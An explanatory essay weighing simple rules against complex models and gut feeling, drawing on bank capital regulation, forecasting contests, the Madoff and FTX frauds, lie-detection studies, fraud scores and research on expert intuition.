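A bank with $50 billion of mortgages, $50 billion of company loans and $6 billion of capital has a leverage ratio of 6%. Basel I (1988), the first international agreement, counted mortgages at 50% and company loans at 100%, so the bank's risk-weighted assets are $75 billion and its risk-weighted capital ratio is 8%, exactly the minimum. Basel II (2004) let large banks estimate the risks with their own models.

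*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 collapsed or needed government help. Before the crisis, those banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant gap, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different.

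Haldane and Madouros then repeated the test on about 8,500 American banks, mostly small, and this time the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 in *Predicting bank failures* and found a similar split by size. The simpler leverage ratio worked better for large banks, which have the most elaborate models, while both ratios were useful for smaller ones.

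Ordinary estimation error could explain part of this. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) used company defaults since 1920 to simulate long histories of loan losses, then checked how often each set of rules left a bank without enough capital. Basel II's formula aims for one such shortfall in 1,000 years. In the simulation, a model that estimated risks from the previous five years fell short ten times as often, while Basel I's fixed weights never fell short for the portfolio as a whole. However, the model required only about two-thirds as much capital as Basel I. Much of Basel I's success in this test came from requiring more capital, which a regulator could also do by raising the model's requirement.

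Aikman and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that banks would choose their models to get a low estimate of risk. Fat Tony would start there, because a bank both produces the estimate and gains when it is low. Suppose the bank in the example adopts a new model that counts mortgages at 20% instead of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets fall to $60 billion and its ratio rises to 10%, though no borrower has become more likely to repay. It could then pay shareholders $1.2 billion and still meet the 8% minimum.

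This can happen without anyone lying. A large bank's models can contain millions of estimated numbers, according to Haldane and Madouros, and a typical credit model rests on only 20 to 30 years of data. Many different estimates are therefore defensible, and a bank that always chooses the one that requires less capital will end up with too little. Haldane and Madouros see "near-limitless scope for arbitrage" in the detail of the weights. In *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?* (2010), Taleb argues that managers with annual bonuses also gain by taking risks that cause large losses only every few years, because they keep the earlier bonuses when the losses arrive. He also complains that regulators had moved banks from hard rules of thumb to model-based measures that helped to hide such risks.

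A leverage limit removes the argument over risk weights, but it can encourage banks to take more risk. Every asset counts the same, so a bank at its limit can earn more by swapping safe government bonds for risky loans without changing its ratio. Basel I had a similar flaw. It gave all company loans the same weight, so banks had a reason to keep the riskiest ones. American banks faced a leverage limit before the crisis, and Haldane and Madouros suggest that this may have pushed them into riskier assets, which would help to explain why the leverage ratio failed to predict their failures. They also offer an alternative explanation, that small banks' risks are easier to model.

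The leverage ratio's good record among the world's largest banks dates from before there was an international limit on it, and a measure's past accuracy is a weaker guide once banks manage their business to satisfy it. Regulators responded by using both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio. On the Bank of England's staff blog, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compare the rules introduced after the crisis, Basel III, to packing a coat, sunscreen and a helmet for a ski trip, since each protects against a different danger. The leverage limit constrains a bank that understates its risks, and the risk-weighted limit constrains one that loads up on risky assets. Using the two limits together makes it harder, though still possible, for a bank to do both at once.

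### Where the complex models won

Simple methods long did well in forecasting contests. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested 22 methods on 111 series of business and economic data, and a very simple one that relied mainly on the latest observations beat more complex ones. Makridakis later organised a series of public contests, the M competitions, and the early rounds gave similar results. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a later review of 97 comparisons, which found that complexity raised forecast errors by 27% on average.

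In the fifth contest, M5, however, a machine-learning method won. In 2020, more than 5,000 teams forecast 28 days of sales for thousands of Walmart products. The winner, a student, used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The winning entry's error was about 22% lower than that of the best standard benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent days more weight.

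The contest suited machine learning because it supplied over 40,000 related series, along with prices and a calendar of events. A model could learn from thousands of other products how a holiday affects sales, which reduces variance without forcing the model to be crude. The results did not favour complexity in general, though, since only about 7.5% of teams beat the best benchmark and fewer than half beat the simplest one, which repeats the last observed value. The winning entry also averaged its models with equal weights, the same method as 1/N.

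A result from finance challenges the usual account of overfitting. In a 2024 article, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou turned 15 economic indicators into as many as 12,000 inputs and trained a model on only 12 months of stock-market returns at a time. The model's out-of-sample investment performance improved as the number of inputs grew, although the New York temperatures example suggests it should have failed badly. This is possible because a model with far more settings than data can fit the past perfectly in countless ways, and the method chooses the fit with the smallest settings, which keeps the variance down.

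Stefan Nagel replied in 2025 that the model had learned very little. With so few months of data, its forecast amounts to a weighted average of the past 12 returns, with the largest weights on the most recent months. The resulting strategy is to bet that recent gains will continue, with smaller positions in volatile periods. This happened to do well in the historical data. When Nagel applied the method to artificial data in which gains tended to reverse, it produced the same strategy and did badly. Kelly and Malamud have defended their broader claim that larger models can predict returns better. But if Nagel is right about this example, a model with 12,000 inputs was equivalent to a simple rule, and the number of inputs is a poor measure of how complex a model's forecasts are.

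Simple rules can also beat pretrained forecasting models, which companies train on huge collections of past series so that they can forecast a new series without further training. Tim (2025), a data scientist who blogs about forecasting, describes how Toner and colleagues tested several early ones on demand data from Huawei's data centres. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, beat all of them on every dataset and at every forecast length. Its error was typically half that of Google's model, TimesFM. Tim suspects that sudden spikes in the data were to blame, since one of the models, Amazon's Chronos, is known to handle them badly.

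Newer models have done better. Amazon's Chronos-2, released in October 2025, comfortably beats the seasonal naive forecast across large public collections of test data. But that baseline could be tougher. Tim contrasts it with one that two electricity researchers used for prices. Their rule repeats last week's price on Mondays, Saturdays and Sundays and yesterday's price on other days, because people use power differently at weekends. Anyone could apply it by hand, but writing it took some knowledge of electricity use.

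### What favours each side

The more a model has to estimate, the more data it needs. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work finding that tallying can match regression when the cues explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten cases per cue, and the cues overlap. Haldane and Madouros found something similar when they fitted a model with five indicators to random samples of American banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. About 5% of the banks failed, so a sample of that size contained only about five failures to learn from. With samples of 1,000, the model beat the equal-chance forecast but still predicted less well than a single measure of liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can quickly sell).

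A single indicator works only if somebody picks the right one. In *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?*, Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023) studied American bank failures from 2000 to 2018 and found that capital predicted them better than liquidity did. Their best models included three machine-learning methods and an ordinary regression.

How much past data is worth using depends on how stable conditions are. Long records give complex models an advantage if the old data still describe the present, as they largely do for holiday shopping habits. Flu forecasts did better with a short memory. But in the simulation by Aikman and colleagues, a short memory made the bank models fail, because five calm years made loans look safe just before a wave of defaults. Loan defaults have a fat tail, which means that rare extremes account for much of the total loss, and recent data usually leave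 those extremes out. In one simulated century of risky loans, a model with a five-year memory ran short of capital five times, and one with a 20-year memory only once. However, a model with a longer memory adjusts more slowly when conditions change permanently.

People who gain from a good score may manipulate the measure, a separate problem that more data will not solve. Banks helped produce the numbers used to judge them, whereas the flu virus could not respond to what Google was measuring. A complex measure gives banks more inputs to adjust, while a simple one leaves fewer gaps that are easier to predict. A regulator can more easily watch for a bank that swaps bonds for risky loans than check a million estimates.

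The winning rules in these comparisons were all written down, so their success tells us little about Tony's hunches. The rule closest to a gut feeling predicts tennis matches from whether people have heard of the players. Goldstein and Gigerenzer recount that at Wimbledon in 2003, ranking players by how many amateurs recognised their names picked 72% of winners, against 69% for the official seedings. Two years later, both methods picked 70%, and at football's 2004 European Championship, name recognition did worse than the average expert. Even here, the researchers applied a fixed formula to a group's survey answers, so they did not test any single fan's feeling about a match.

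Some rules still require judgement to apply. Katsikopoulos and colleagues praise the historian Allan Lichtman's system for predicting American presidential elections, which pointed to Donald Trump in 2016. The system simply counts how many of 13 statements are true, but one of them is that the challenger is not charismatic, and someone has to judge whether that is so. In 2024 Lichtman used the system to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost.

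## How well do suspicion and attention to incentives detect fraud?

In most of those comparisons, nobody was trying to deceive the forecaster. Tony is supposed to be at his best when somebody is. The frauds of Bernard Madoff and Sam Bankman-Fried give some idea of how suspicion like his works in practice.

### Madoff: five minutes and four hours

Madoff ran a respected stockbroking firm in New York and also managed money for rich families, charities and investment funds. The money management business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays existing clients with money from new ones. It lasted until December 2008, when he ran short of cash and confessed. His clients' statements at the time showed about $65 billion in securities he had never bought.

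Harry Markopolos was managing options portfolios at a Boston firm in late 1999 when a colleague told him about Madoff's remarkable returns. The firm wanted Markopolos to copy Madoff's strategy so it could compete for clients. According to *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he read a one-page marketing sheet and suspected fraud within five minutes.

The sheet described a strategy called split-strike conversion. Madoff claimed to buy shares in 30 to 35 large companies that together tracked the S&P 100 index. He also claimed to buy put options, which pay out if the index falls far enough, and to sell call options, which bring in money upfront but give up any gains above a set level. Such a portfolio should still rise and fall with the market, but by less. Markopolos had run a similar product, and it lost money in bad months.

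He then spent about four hours on calculations. The notes he gave the SEC, now in its *Requested Files* (2001), compare Madoff's returns with the S&P 500 index over 87 months. The index fell in 26 of those months, and Madoff reported a loss in three. In August 1998 the index dropped by 14.58%, while Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. The correlation between the two was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they move in perfect step. Markopolos would have expected about 0.5.

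Markopolos's other main test used the options tables in the Wall Street Journal. Madoff's strategy required calls and puts covering the full value of his shares. Markopolos thought Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion, and all the outstanding calls on the index covered about $7.9 billion of shares. Madoff would have needed roughly 40% to 90% of those calls, and no trader had noticed a customer that large.

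Markopolos's claims about his early evidence grew stronger over time. In 2009 he told Congress that his hardest evidence "right at the beginning" was that Madoff was several times the size of the whole market for these options, according to the transcript in the U.S. House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009). That may have been true by 2005, when he estimated the fund at $30 billion, but it doesn't match his early figures. He also testified that he had proved the fraud mathematically in under four hours, but he wrote in his early notes, "I have no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions".

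The notes were closer to the truth. The calculations showed that the advertised strategy could not have produced the reported returns, but not what had produced them. Markopolos thought Madoff might be front-running, which means buying shares just before filling customers' orders that will push up the price. He estimated that this could earn 3 to 12 cents a share, enough to make the returns real but illegal. He ruled it out only later, when the fund had grown so large that Madoff's brokerage customers would have noticed the front-running.

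The case therefore gives mixed support to Tony's approach. The suspicion was quick and correct, but it came from a derivatives specialist who had traded nearly the same product and had never met Madoff, so it provides little evidence about a general ability to spot crooks. It also led quickly to a short, explicit test that anyone with a newspaper and a spreadsheet could repeat.

### Why the regulator missed it

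Markopolos took his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, in May 2000. He sent longer versions in 2001 and 2005, the last titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", with about 30 warning signs. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), by the SEC's inspector general, reports six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. The SEC conducted two investigations and three examinations in that time, but never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff was trading.

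The SEC came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which shares, but they got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, an official wrote to an institution that Madoff said he used to settle trades. It replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, and the official assumed that the trades had gone through a foreign broker, according to passages from the inspector general's report in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. In 2006 investigators asked Madoff for his account number at the Depository Trust Company. "I thought it was the end game, over," he said afterwards. He expected them to call the company on Monday morning, but nobody did.

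The examiners in 2004 and 2005 were suspicious, but they concentrated on front-running, which was the wrong crime. Some of Madoff's investors had a similar theory and found it reassuring. According to Markopolos's notes, investors were hearing that the returns came from the brokerage's knowledge of its customers' orders. They believed they had found the sucker, as Tony's motto recommends, in those customers.

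Officials also asked who stood to gain, and the answer misled them. In a November 2005 e-mail, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, SEC examiner Lamore (2005) told colleagues that Markopolos's motive was to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud, and called his report a fishing expedition. *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (Insurance Journal, 2009) reports that a colleague had "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". Markopolos had written in his early notes that he deserved any reward available. But according to the message Lamore was discussing, the SEC paid bounties only in insider-trading cases. Markopolos could have received one for exposing front-running, but he now saw only "a slight chance" of that, and the bounty didn't cover the Ponzi scheme he thought likely.

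Markopolos misjudged the SEC's motives when he told Congress that it was captive to the industry and afraid of Madoff. Kotz interviewed 122 people and found no financial or other improper connection that had influenced the staff's work, and no sign that senior officials had interfered. One SEC official had a relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her. That would have convinced Tony that the SEC was compromised, but Kotz found no evidence that the relationship affected the examinations. He blamed inexperienced teams that planned badly and, when they caught Madoff in a contradiction, asked him about it and accepted his answer. The Washington Times (2009) quotes Kotz as saying they were "too trusting".

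In fairness to the staff, Markopolos was a difficult informant. In his notes, he offered to join an SEC team undercover if given a new identity, a disguise and proper pay. An SEC branch chief took an "instant dislike" to him and declined his file, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. A congressman at the hearing also said that the SEC receives tens of thousands of complaints, most of which could not have concerned a fraud as large as Madoff's. That volume is a good reason to doubt some informants, but it doesn't excuse failing to make a phone call.

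The failed examinations also did harm. Kotz found that Madoff reassured hesitant investors by telling them the SEC had looked at his business. Meanwhile, several private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

### FTX: who saw it coming?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. He also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, much of which had gone to Alameda. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy.

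Some of the warning signs were public. The same man controlled both an exchange and a large trader on it, which was an obvious conflict of interest. After he described one popular kind of crypto investment on a Bloomberg podcast in April 2022, the columnist Matt Levine remarked that he seemed to be in the Ponzi business. In August the agency that insures American bank deposits ordered FTX's American arm to stop implying that the agency protected its customers. None of this showed that customers' deposits were missing, and plenty of other crypto companies had conflicts of interest and careless advertising but had not stolen anything.

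Insiders had more evidence than outsiders. Ricki Heicklen, a former trader who reviewed Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried for the magazine Asterisk, recounts that Alameda's whole management team and half its staff quit in April 2018. They thought Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless, and the firm did not know how much money it had. The people who stayed or joined later tended to be more trusting or less scrupulous, so the company became less likely to produce a whistleblower as it grew.

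Heicklen had a similar experience. In early 2022 she was about to join a crypto firm that Bankman-Fried funded when the details alarmed a lawyer who knew about financial fraud. Heicklen sent her new employers a few dozen questions, and within hours they told her not to come to work the next day. By May she needed a job and still flew to the Bahamas, where she soon had one at a charity with money from FTX's foundation. She writes that it seemed absurd to keep her distance just because the "vibes felt off". Her gut feeling was right, but she had no way to tell how much weight it deserved, and she had a good salary to weigh against it.

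A balance sheet did more than anyone's instinct to bring down FTX. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's finances, which showed that much of its $14.6 billion in assets was a token FTX had created. Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its holding of the token. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Zhao clearly stood to gain if a competitor failed, but anyone who ignored his warning for that reason, as the SEC's examiners had ignored Markopolos, would have lost money.

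Bankman-Fried had many admirers in the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to better reasoning, but he also attracted large institutional investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia put more than $200 million into FTX, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan put in $95 million. On The Motte, a discussion forum, one poster argued that he had duped many rationalists because they lacked Tony's suspicion. Another commenter replied with a long list of other kinds of dupes, including billionaires who bought fake old wine and investors in WeWork, the office-rental company.

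The same commenter had known many real Fat Tonys, including estate agents, salesmen and people who renovate houses to sell. In his experience, they would have called the coin crooked after three heads, and they also believed in "hot" slot machines. He added that great salesmen are often easy to sell to. These are one person's impressions, but he also made a point that is harder to dismiss, which is that Fat Tonys will always be right if we give people that name only after they have been right.

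### Can people tell who is lying?

Psychologists have often tested how well people detect lies, usually by showing them a video of someone who is either lying or telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and wrongly called 39% of the true statements lies. Experts, such as police officers, were no better than anyone else.

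In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second analysis to check whether that average concealed a few gifted lie detectors. They found that the best judges scored no higher than chance would produce in a group that large. People differed far more in how readily they believed others than in how well they told lies from truth. Some speakers also seemed credible whether or not they were lying, which would help someone running a fraud like Madoff's.

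Suspicious people do not seem to be better at detecting lies. In *Not Pollyannas*, Nancy Carter and Mark Weber (2010) found that most people expected a distrustful manager to be better than a trusting one at spotting liars in job interviews. But when they showed people videos of interviews in which some candidates had lied, the more trusting viewers detected the lies better. Perhaps trusting people get more practice because they deal with more strangers. The result could also be a quirk of one study, and it doesn't show that becoming more trusting would make anyone more accurate.

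These experiments are limited because the judges meet a stranger, have no background information, and can't check anything. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had discovered a real lie, fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke and behaved at the time. Most had heard something from a third party, found physical evidence or received a confession, often much later. By contrast, the SEC's staff interviewed Madoff and then failed to follow up with anyone else.

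Corruption might be easier to see than a single lie. In *Inferring Whether Officials Are Corruptible From Looking at Their Faces* (Chujun Lin, Ralph Adolphs and Michael Alvarez, 2018), volunteers looked at photographs of American politicians they did not recognise and rated how corruptible each one looked. Some of the politicians had been convicted of corruption and the rest had clean records. The combined ratings separated the two groups nearly 70% of the time. A further study found a similar link between ratings and breaches of campaign finance law. Volunteers also rated the same man as more corruptible when the researchers digitally widened his face.

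Politicians who look corruptible could be convicted more often even if a wide face is no sign of bad character. People may offer them more bribes, or investigators and juries may be readier to pursue and convict them. In the second case, the courts would share the volunteers' prejudice, and the conviction records could not be used to detect it. The 70% figure also came from pooling many people's ratings in a sample with a much higher share of corrupt politicians than one would expect in a real legislature, so one voter looking at a poster would do worse.

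### Who gains?

Tony would probably object that he looks at incentives, not faces. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond et al., 2013) tested how well people detect lies from incentives. Participants who knew whether a speaker had a reason to lie could tell almost perfectly who was lying. They did worse when they could also watch the speaker, because they let demeanour override what they knew. This is the best experimental support for Tony's method, but the experiment was set up so that having a reason to lie coincided with lying.

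Incentives seldom distinguish liars from honest people so clearly. Every fund manager gains by reporting high returns. If honest and dishonest managers alike would all profit from lying, knowing that a particular manager would profit doesn't change the odds that he is committing fraud.

We learn more from an incentive when somebody fails to act on it. Around 2003, an employee of a firm with money in Madoff's fund wondered in an internal e-mail, now among the SEC's exhibits, why Madoff let an outside group earn $100 million a year in fees for doing nothing. An honest manager with such a record would have kept the fees. Investors had also told Markopolos that Madoff was in effect borrowing their money at about 15.5% a year, and he asked why anyone with such steady profits would not borrow more cheaply from a bank. One possible reason is that a lender or rating agency would have wanted to inspect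 the business.

Both questions compare Madoff with an honest man in the same position, so they are much better than asking whether Madoff would benefit from a fraud. Even so, the e-mail's writer did not conclude that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. He worried about conflicts of interest that might attract a regulator, and noted that the fund was the best in the portfolio for its level of risk.

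### What an accusation is worth

When fraud is rare, most of the companies that even a good detector flags are honest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud, a base rate of 5%, and that a detector flags 80% of the fraudulent companies and 20% of the honest ones. It flags 40 fraudulent companies and 190 honest ones, so about 17% of the companies it flags are fraudulent.

The true base rate is hard to know because successful frauds stay hidden. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate it in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which followed the fraud at its client Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and their accounts came under closer scrutiny. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra frauds found among them show how much fraud usually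 goes unnoticed. Dyck and colleagues conclude that only about a third of frauds are normally detected, and that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a likely range of 7% to 14%.

If Andersen's clients were worse than average, the hidden share is smaller. The base rate also depends on what counts as fraud, because misleading investors about a bad quarter is much more common than inventing $65 billion of securities.

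The table shows how often an accusation would be right at three base rates. The figures for demeanour come from Bond and DePaulo. Those for faces are based on the assumption that the pooled volunteers had equal false-positive and false-negative rates. The last row covers a statistical fraud score described below.

| Basis of the accusation | Frauds or lies caught | Honest cases accused | Right if base rate is 1% | Right if 5% | Right if 10% |
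|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeanour | 47% | 39% | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| Pooled ratings of faces | 70% | 30% | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| The test in the example | 80% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 31% |
| Beneish score | 76% | 17.5% | 4% | 19% | 33% |

Judging by demeanour raises a 5% chance of dishonesty to 6%, which is hardly worth the meeting.

An accusation that is right one time in six may be an excellent reason to investigate further, though it doesn't justify a conviction. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it will flag 32 of the 40 frauds and 38 of the 190 honest companies that the first test flagged, so 46% of the companies flagged twice will be frauds. A second opinion based on the same clue would not have this effect. In Madoff's case, the Depository Trust Company's records would have been a far better second test than this hypothetical one, because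 they didn't depend on anything he said.

### Fraud scores

In 1999 the accounting researcher Messod Beneish published a formula, usually called the M-score, for spotting companies that manipulate their profits. It uses eight figures from two years of accounts, most of them ratios in which 1 means no change from the previous year. One compares customers' unpaid bills with sales, because a company that invents sales never collects the money. Another measures how much of the reported profit did not arrive as cash.

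A company whose ratios are all 1, and whose profit all arrived as cash, scores −2.48. If the amount customers owe it rises by half relative to sales, the score rises by 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46. If non-cash profit also equals 6% of its assets, the score rises by another 0.06 × 4.679 = 0.28. The score is then −1.74, just above the common threshold of −1.78, so the formula flags the company as a possible manipulator.

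Beneish chose the weights by fitting a statistical model to 50 known manipulators and 1,708 other companies, so the score is an explicit model, though a small one that anyone can apply by hand. In that sample, it caught 76% of the manipulators and wrongly flagged 17.5% of the other companies. When he tested it on 24 manipulators and 624 other companies he had held back, it caught only about half of the manipulators. This weaker performance on new data resembles that of the overfitted temperature curves.

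In 1998, some students at Cornell University used the M-score to flag Enron, three years before the company collapsed. They deserve credit, but the formula flags about one honest company in six, so it will also have flagged hundreds of honest companies that year. People who retell the Enron story leave out those false alarms.

Larger models have not clearly solved the problem. In 2020 Yang Bao and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on 28 items taken directly from company accounts, and reported that it predicted fraud better than older models based on ratios that experts had chosen. A fraud often runs for several years, so the same case can appear in both the training data and the test data. Bao and colleagues had tried to prevent this, but Stephen Walker (2021) showed that they had relabelled some of the long-running frauds in a way that let the overlap back in, and argued that the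 model's advantage depended on this overlap. Bao and colleagues later published a correction.

*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and David Vorst, 2022) examined whether seven such models are worth using. Even the best raised more than 100 false alarms for every fraud it caught. All seven were too costly for auditors, who would have to investigate each alarm. The M-score paid off for investors, presumably because they can respond to a false alarm by buying a different share. Beneish had an interest in that result because he devised the M-score, but anyone can check the paper's arithmetic.

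Hidden fraud makes these records look worse than they are. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of companies are committing fraud and that only a third of frauds ever come to light. If a detector caught 80% of frauds and wrongly flagged 20% of honest companies, then among 1,000 companies it would flag 80 of the 100 committing fraud, along with 180 honest ones. About 31% of its flags would be correct. But a researcher who counted only the frauds that came to light would credit it with about 27 hits in 260 and conclude that 10% were correct.

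Recent work has moved from ratios to language models that read what companies write. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) is a set of test questions based on companies' original filings and their later corrections. The questions cover whether managers' explanation of their profits matches the real causes, where the original account was misleading, and what type of manipulation took place. Answering them is closer to an auditor's work than checking a list of ratios. However, the answers come from the corrections, so the questions cover only cases that somebody had already uncovered. A good score would not show how many false alarms an auditor should expect from a thousand ordinary companies.

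### Fraud that the model leaves out

A different complaint about formal models is that some of them leave out fraud altogether. William K. Black, a criminologist and former bank regulator, makes this complaint about economists' models of chief executives, and his examples are two that the Nobel laureate Roger Myerson published in 2012.

One of Myerson's models deals with bankers who gamble with other people's money. Its remedy is to hold back most of a chief executive's pay until he leaves, and to pay it only if the bank has been profitable. Black objects that the model treats reported profit as true profit, although the chief executive has much control over the reports. An executive who will lose a fortune if the bank reports a loss has a strong reason to hide any losses. The remedy would then encourage what Black calls control fraud, in which the head of a seemingly legitimate company uses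 it to cheat others. Shareholders may not stop him, since false profits can raise the value of their shares.

In the model, people can choose how much risk to take but cannot lie about the result. This makes it a purer example of the ludic fallacy than the casino.

Black's best evidence against formal models, however, comes from formal economics. He relies on *Looting* (1993), in which George Akerlof and Paul Romer modelled owners who deliberately bankrupt a firm for profit and explained why they would prefer a sure gain from looting to a gamble. Economists can include fraud in a model when they think of it, so the fault in Myerson's model is one assumption. Black also argues that if economists took seriously their premise that executives maximise their own wealth, they would have to predict endemic fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 90% of large companies are not committing securities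 fraud in a given year. That counts against the premise, which Black also rejects, and is a reason not to replace a model that omits fraud with a hunch that fraud is everywhere.

### The suspicions that came to nothing

In his early notes to the SEC, Markopolos claimed that every time he had thought a company's or manager's numbers were too good to be true, there had been fraud. He did not list the cases, so nobody can tell how many he had in mind, whether he had forgotten any, or what he counted as confirmation.

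Even the official inquiry into Madoff has a version of this problem. Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million e-mails, including every one from three SEC offices over ten years that contained the word "Madoff". This was the right way to find out what the SEC had known about him, but it can't show how many honest managers also attracted six detailed complaints, and so how alarming six complaints should have seemed at the time. The complaints about Madoff deserved attention however common such complaints were, because they contained specific claims that SEC staff could have checked.

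Counting every suspicion, including the mistaken ones, would sometimes strengthen the case for suspicion. In an earlier study of frauds at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. They found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous accusations. So an informant who hopes to be paid is not obviously a worse source, contrary to what the SEC's examiners assumed in 2005.

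Markopolos's later career includes one of the missing cases. In August 2019 he accused General Electric of a $38 billion accounting fraud, "bigger" than Enron's, and said that the company would probably go bankrupt. He was working with a hedge fund that had bet against the shares and would give him part of its profits. The shares fell 11% in a day. In 2020 the company paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about its power and insurance businesses, so he had been looking in roughly the right places. But it did not go bankrupt, and no fraud on the scale of Enron's has come to light. His accusation could be scored as a hit or a false alarm, depending on how wrong the accounts had to be for him to count as right, and he would have needed to specify that before the shares fell.

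## When does experience make a quick judgement reliable?

Markopolos suspected Madoff within five minutes, partly because he had run a similar product himself. People usually defend gut feeling by pointing to experience like his. Psychologists have studied such experience in two traditions, whose members long had little sympathy for each other. Those in one tradition compared experts with formulas and mostly found that the experts did worse, while those in the other watched experts at work and mostly admired them.

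### Clinicians against formulas

The first tradition began with the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies. They compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it the same way every time. The human judges were mostly clinical psychologists, predicting such things as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

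In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons of formulas with human judges, most of them from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the judges in eight, and the other 65 showed no real difference. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. This advantage is modest, but a formula that only matches a clinician is still much cheaper to run.

Inconsistency explains much of the clinicians' disadvantage. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements to estimate how much weight that clinician gave to each of the 11 test scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used the same test scores as the clinician but weighted them the same way every time. In the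 terms used earlier for forecasting errors, the formula kept the clinician's bias and removed some of the variance.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, when he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each interview he felt he knew the candidate and could predict his performance in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this confidence the illusion of validity.

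### How fire commanders decide

Gary Klein, also a psychologist, started from a much more encouraging example. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 American fire officers about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. The officers had served for 23 years on average. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. The officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, they recognised the situation as typical and took the usual action for it. Most of the decisions took less than a minute.

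Klein and his colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. It works roughly like this:

1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises a familiar kind of fire.
2. That brings to mind a goal, a usual first action and some expectations about what will happen next.
3. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the action in this particular building.
4. If it works in his imagination, he gives the order. If it nearly works, he adjusts it, and if it fails, he moves on to the next most usual action.
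5. He watches whether his expectations come true, and reassesses the situation if they don't.

One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign on a motorway bridge. He thought first of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the harness. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason. Then he remembered that the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders fasten from behind, and he sent for one. All this took him less than a minute.

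The woman was slender and slipped through the belt, but a second crew waiting on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists, but ropes were no longer commonly used for rescues and the idea had not occurred to him. Considering one option at a time is fast because the person deciding stops at the first that seems workable, but this also means they can miss a better one.

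Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the center of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he had noticed a mismatch, since a fire that hot should have been louder and the water should have had more effect. If they are right, the officer sensed that the usual assumptions had failed before he knew why, as Taleb claims Tony does.

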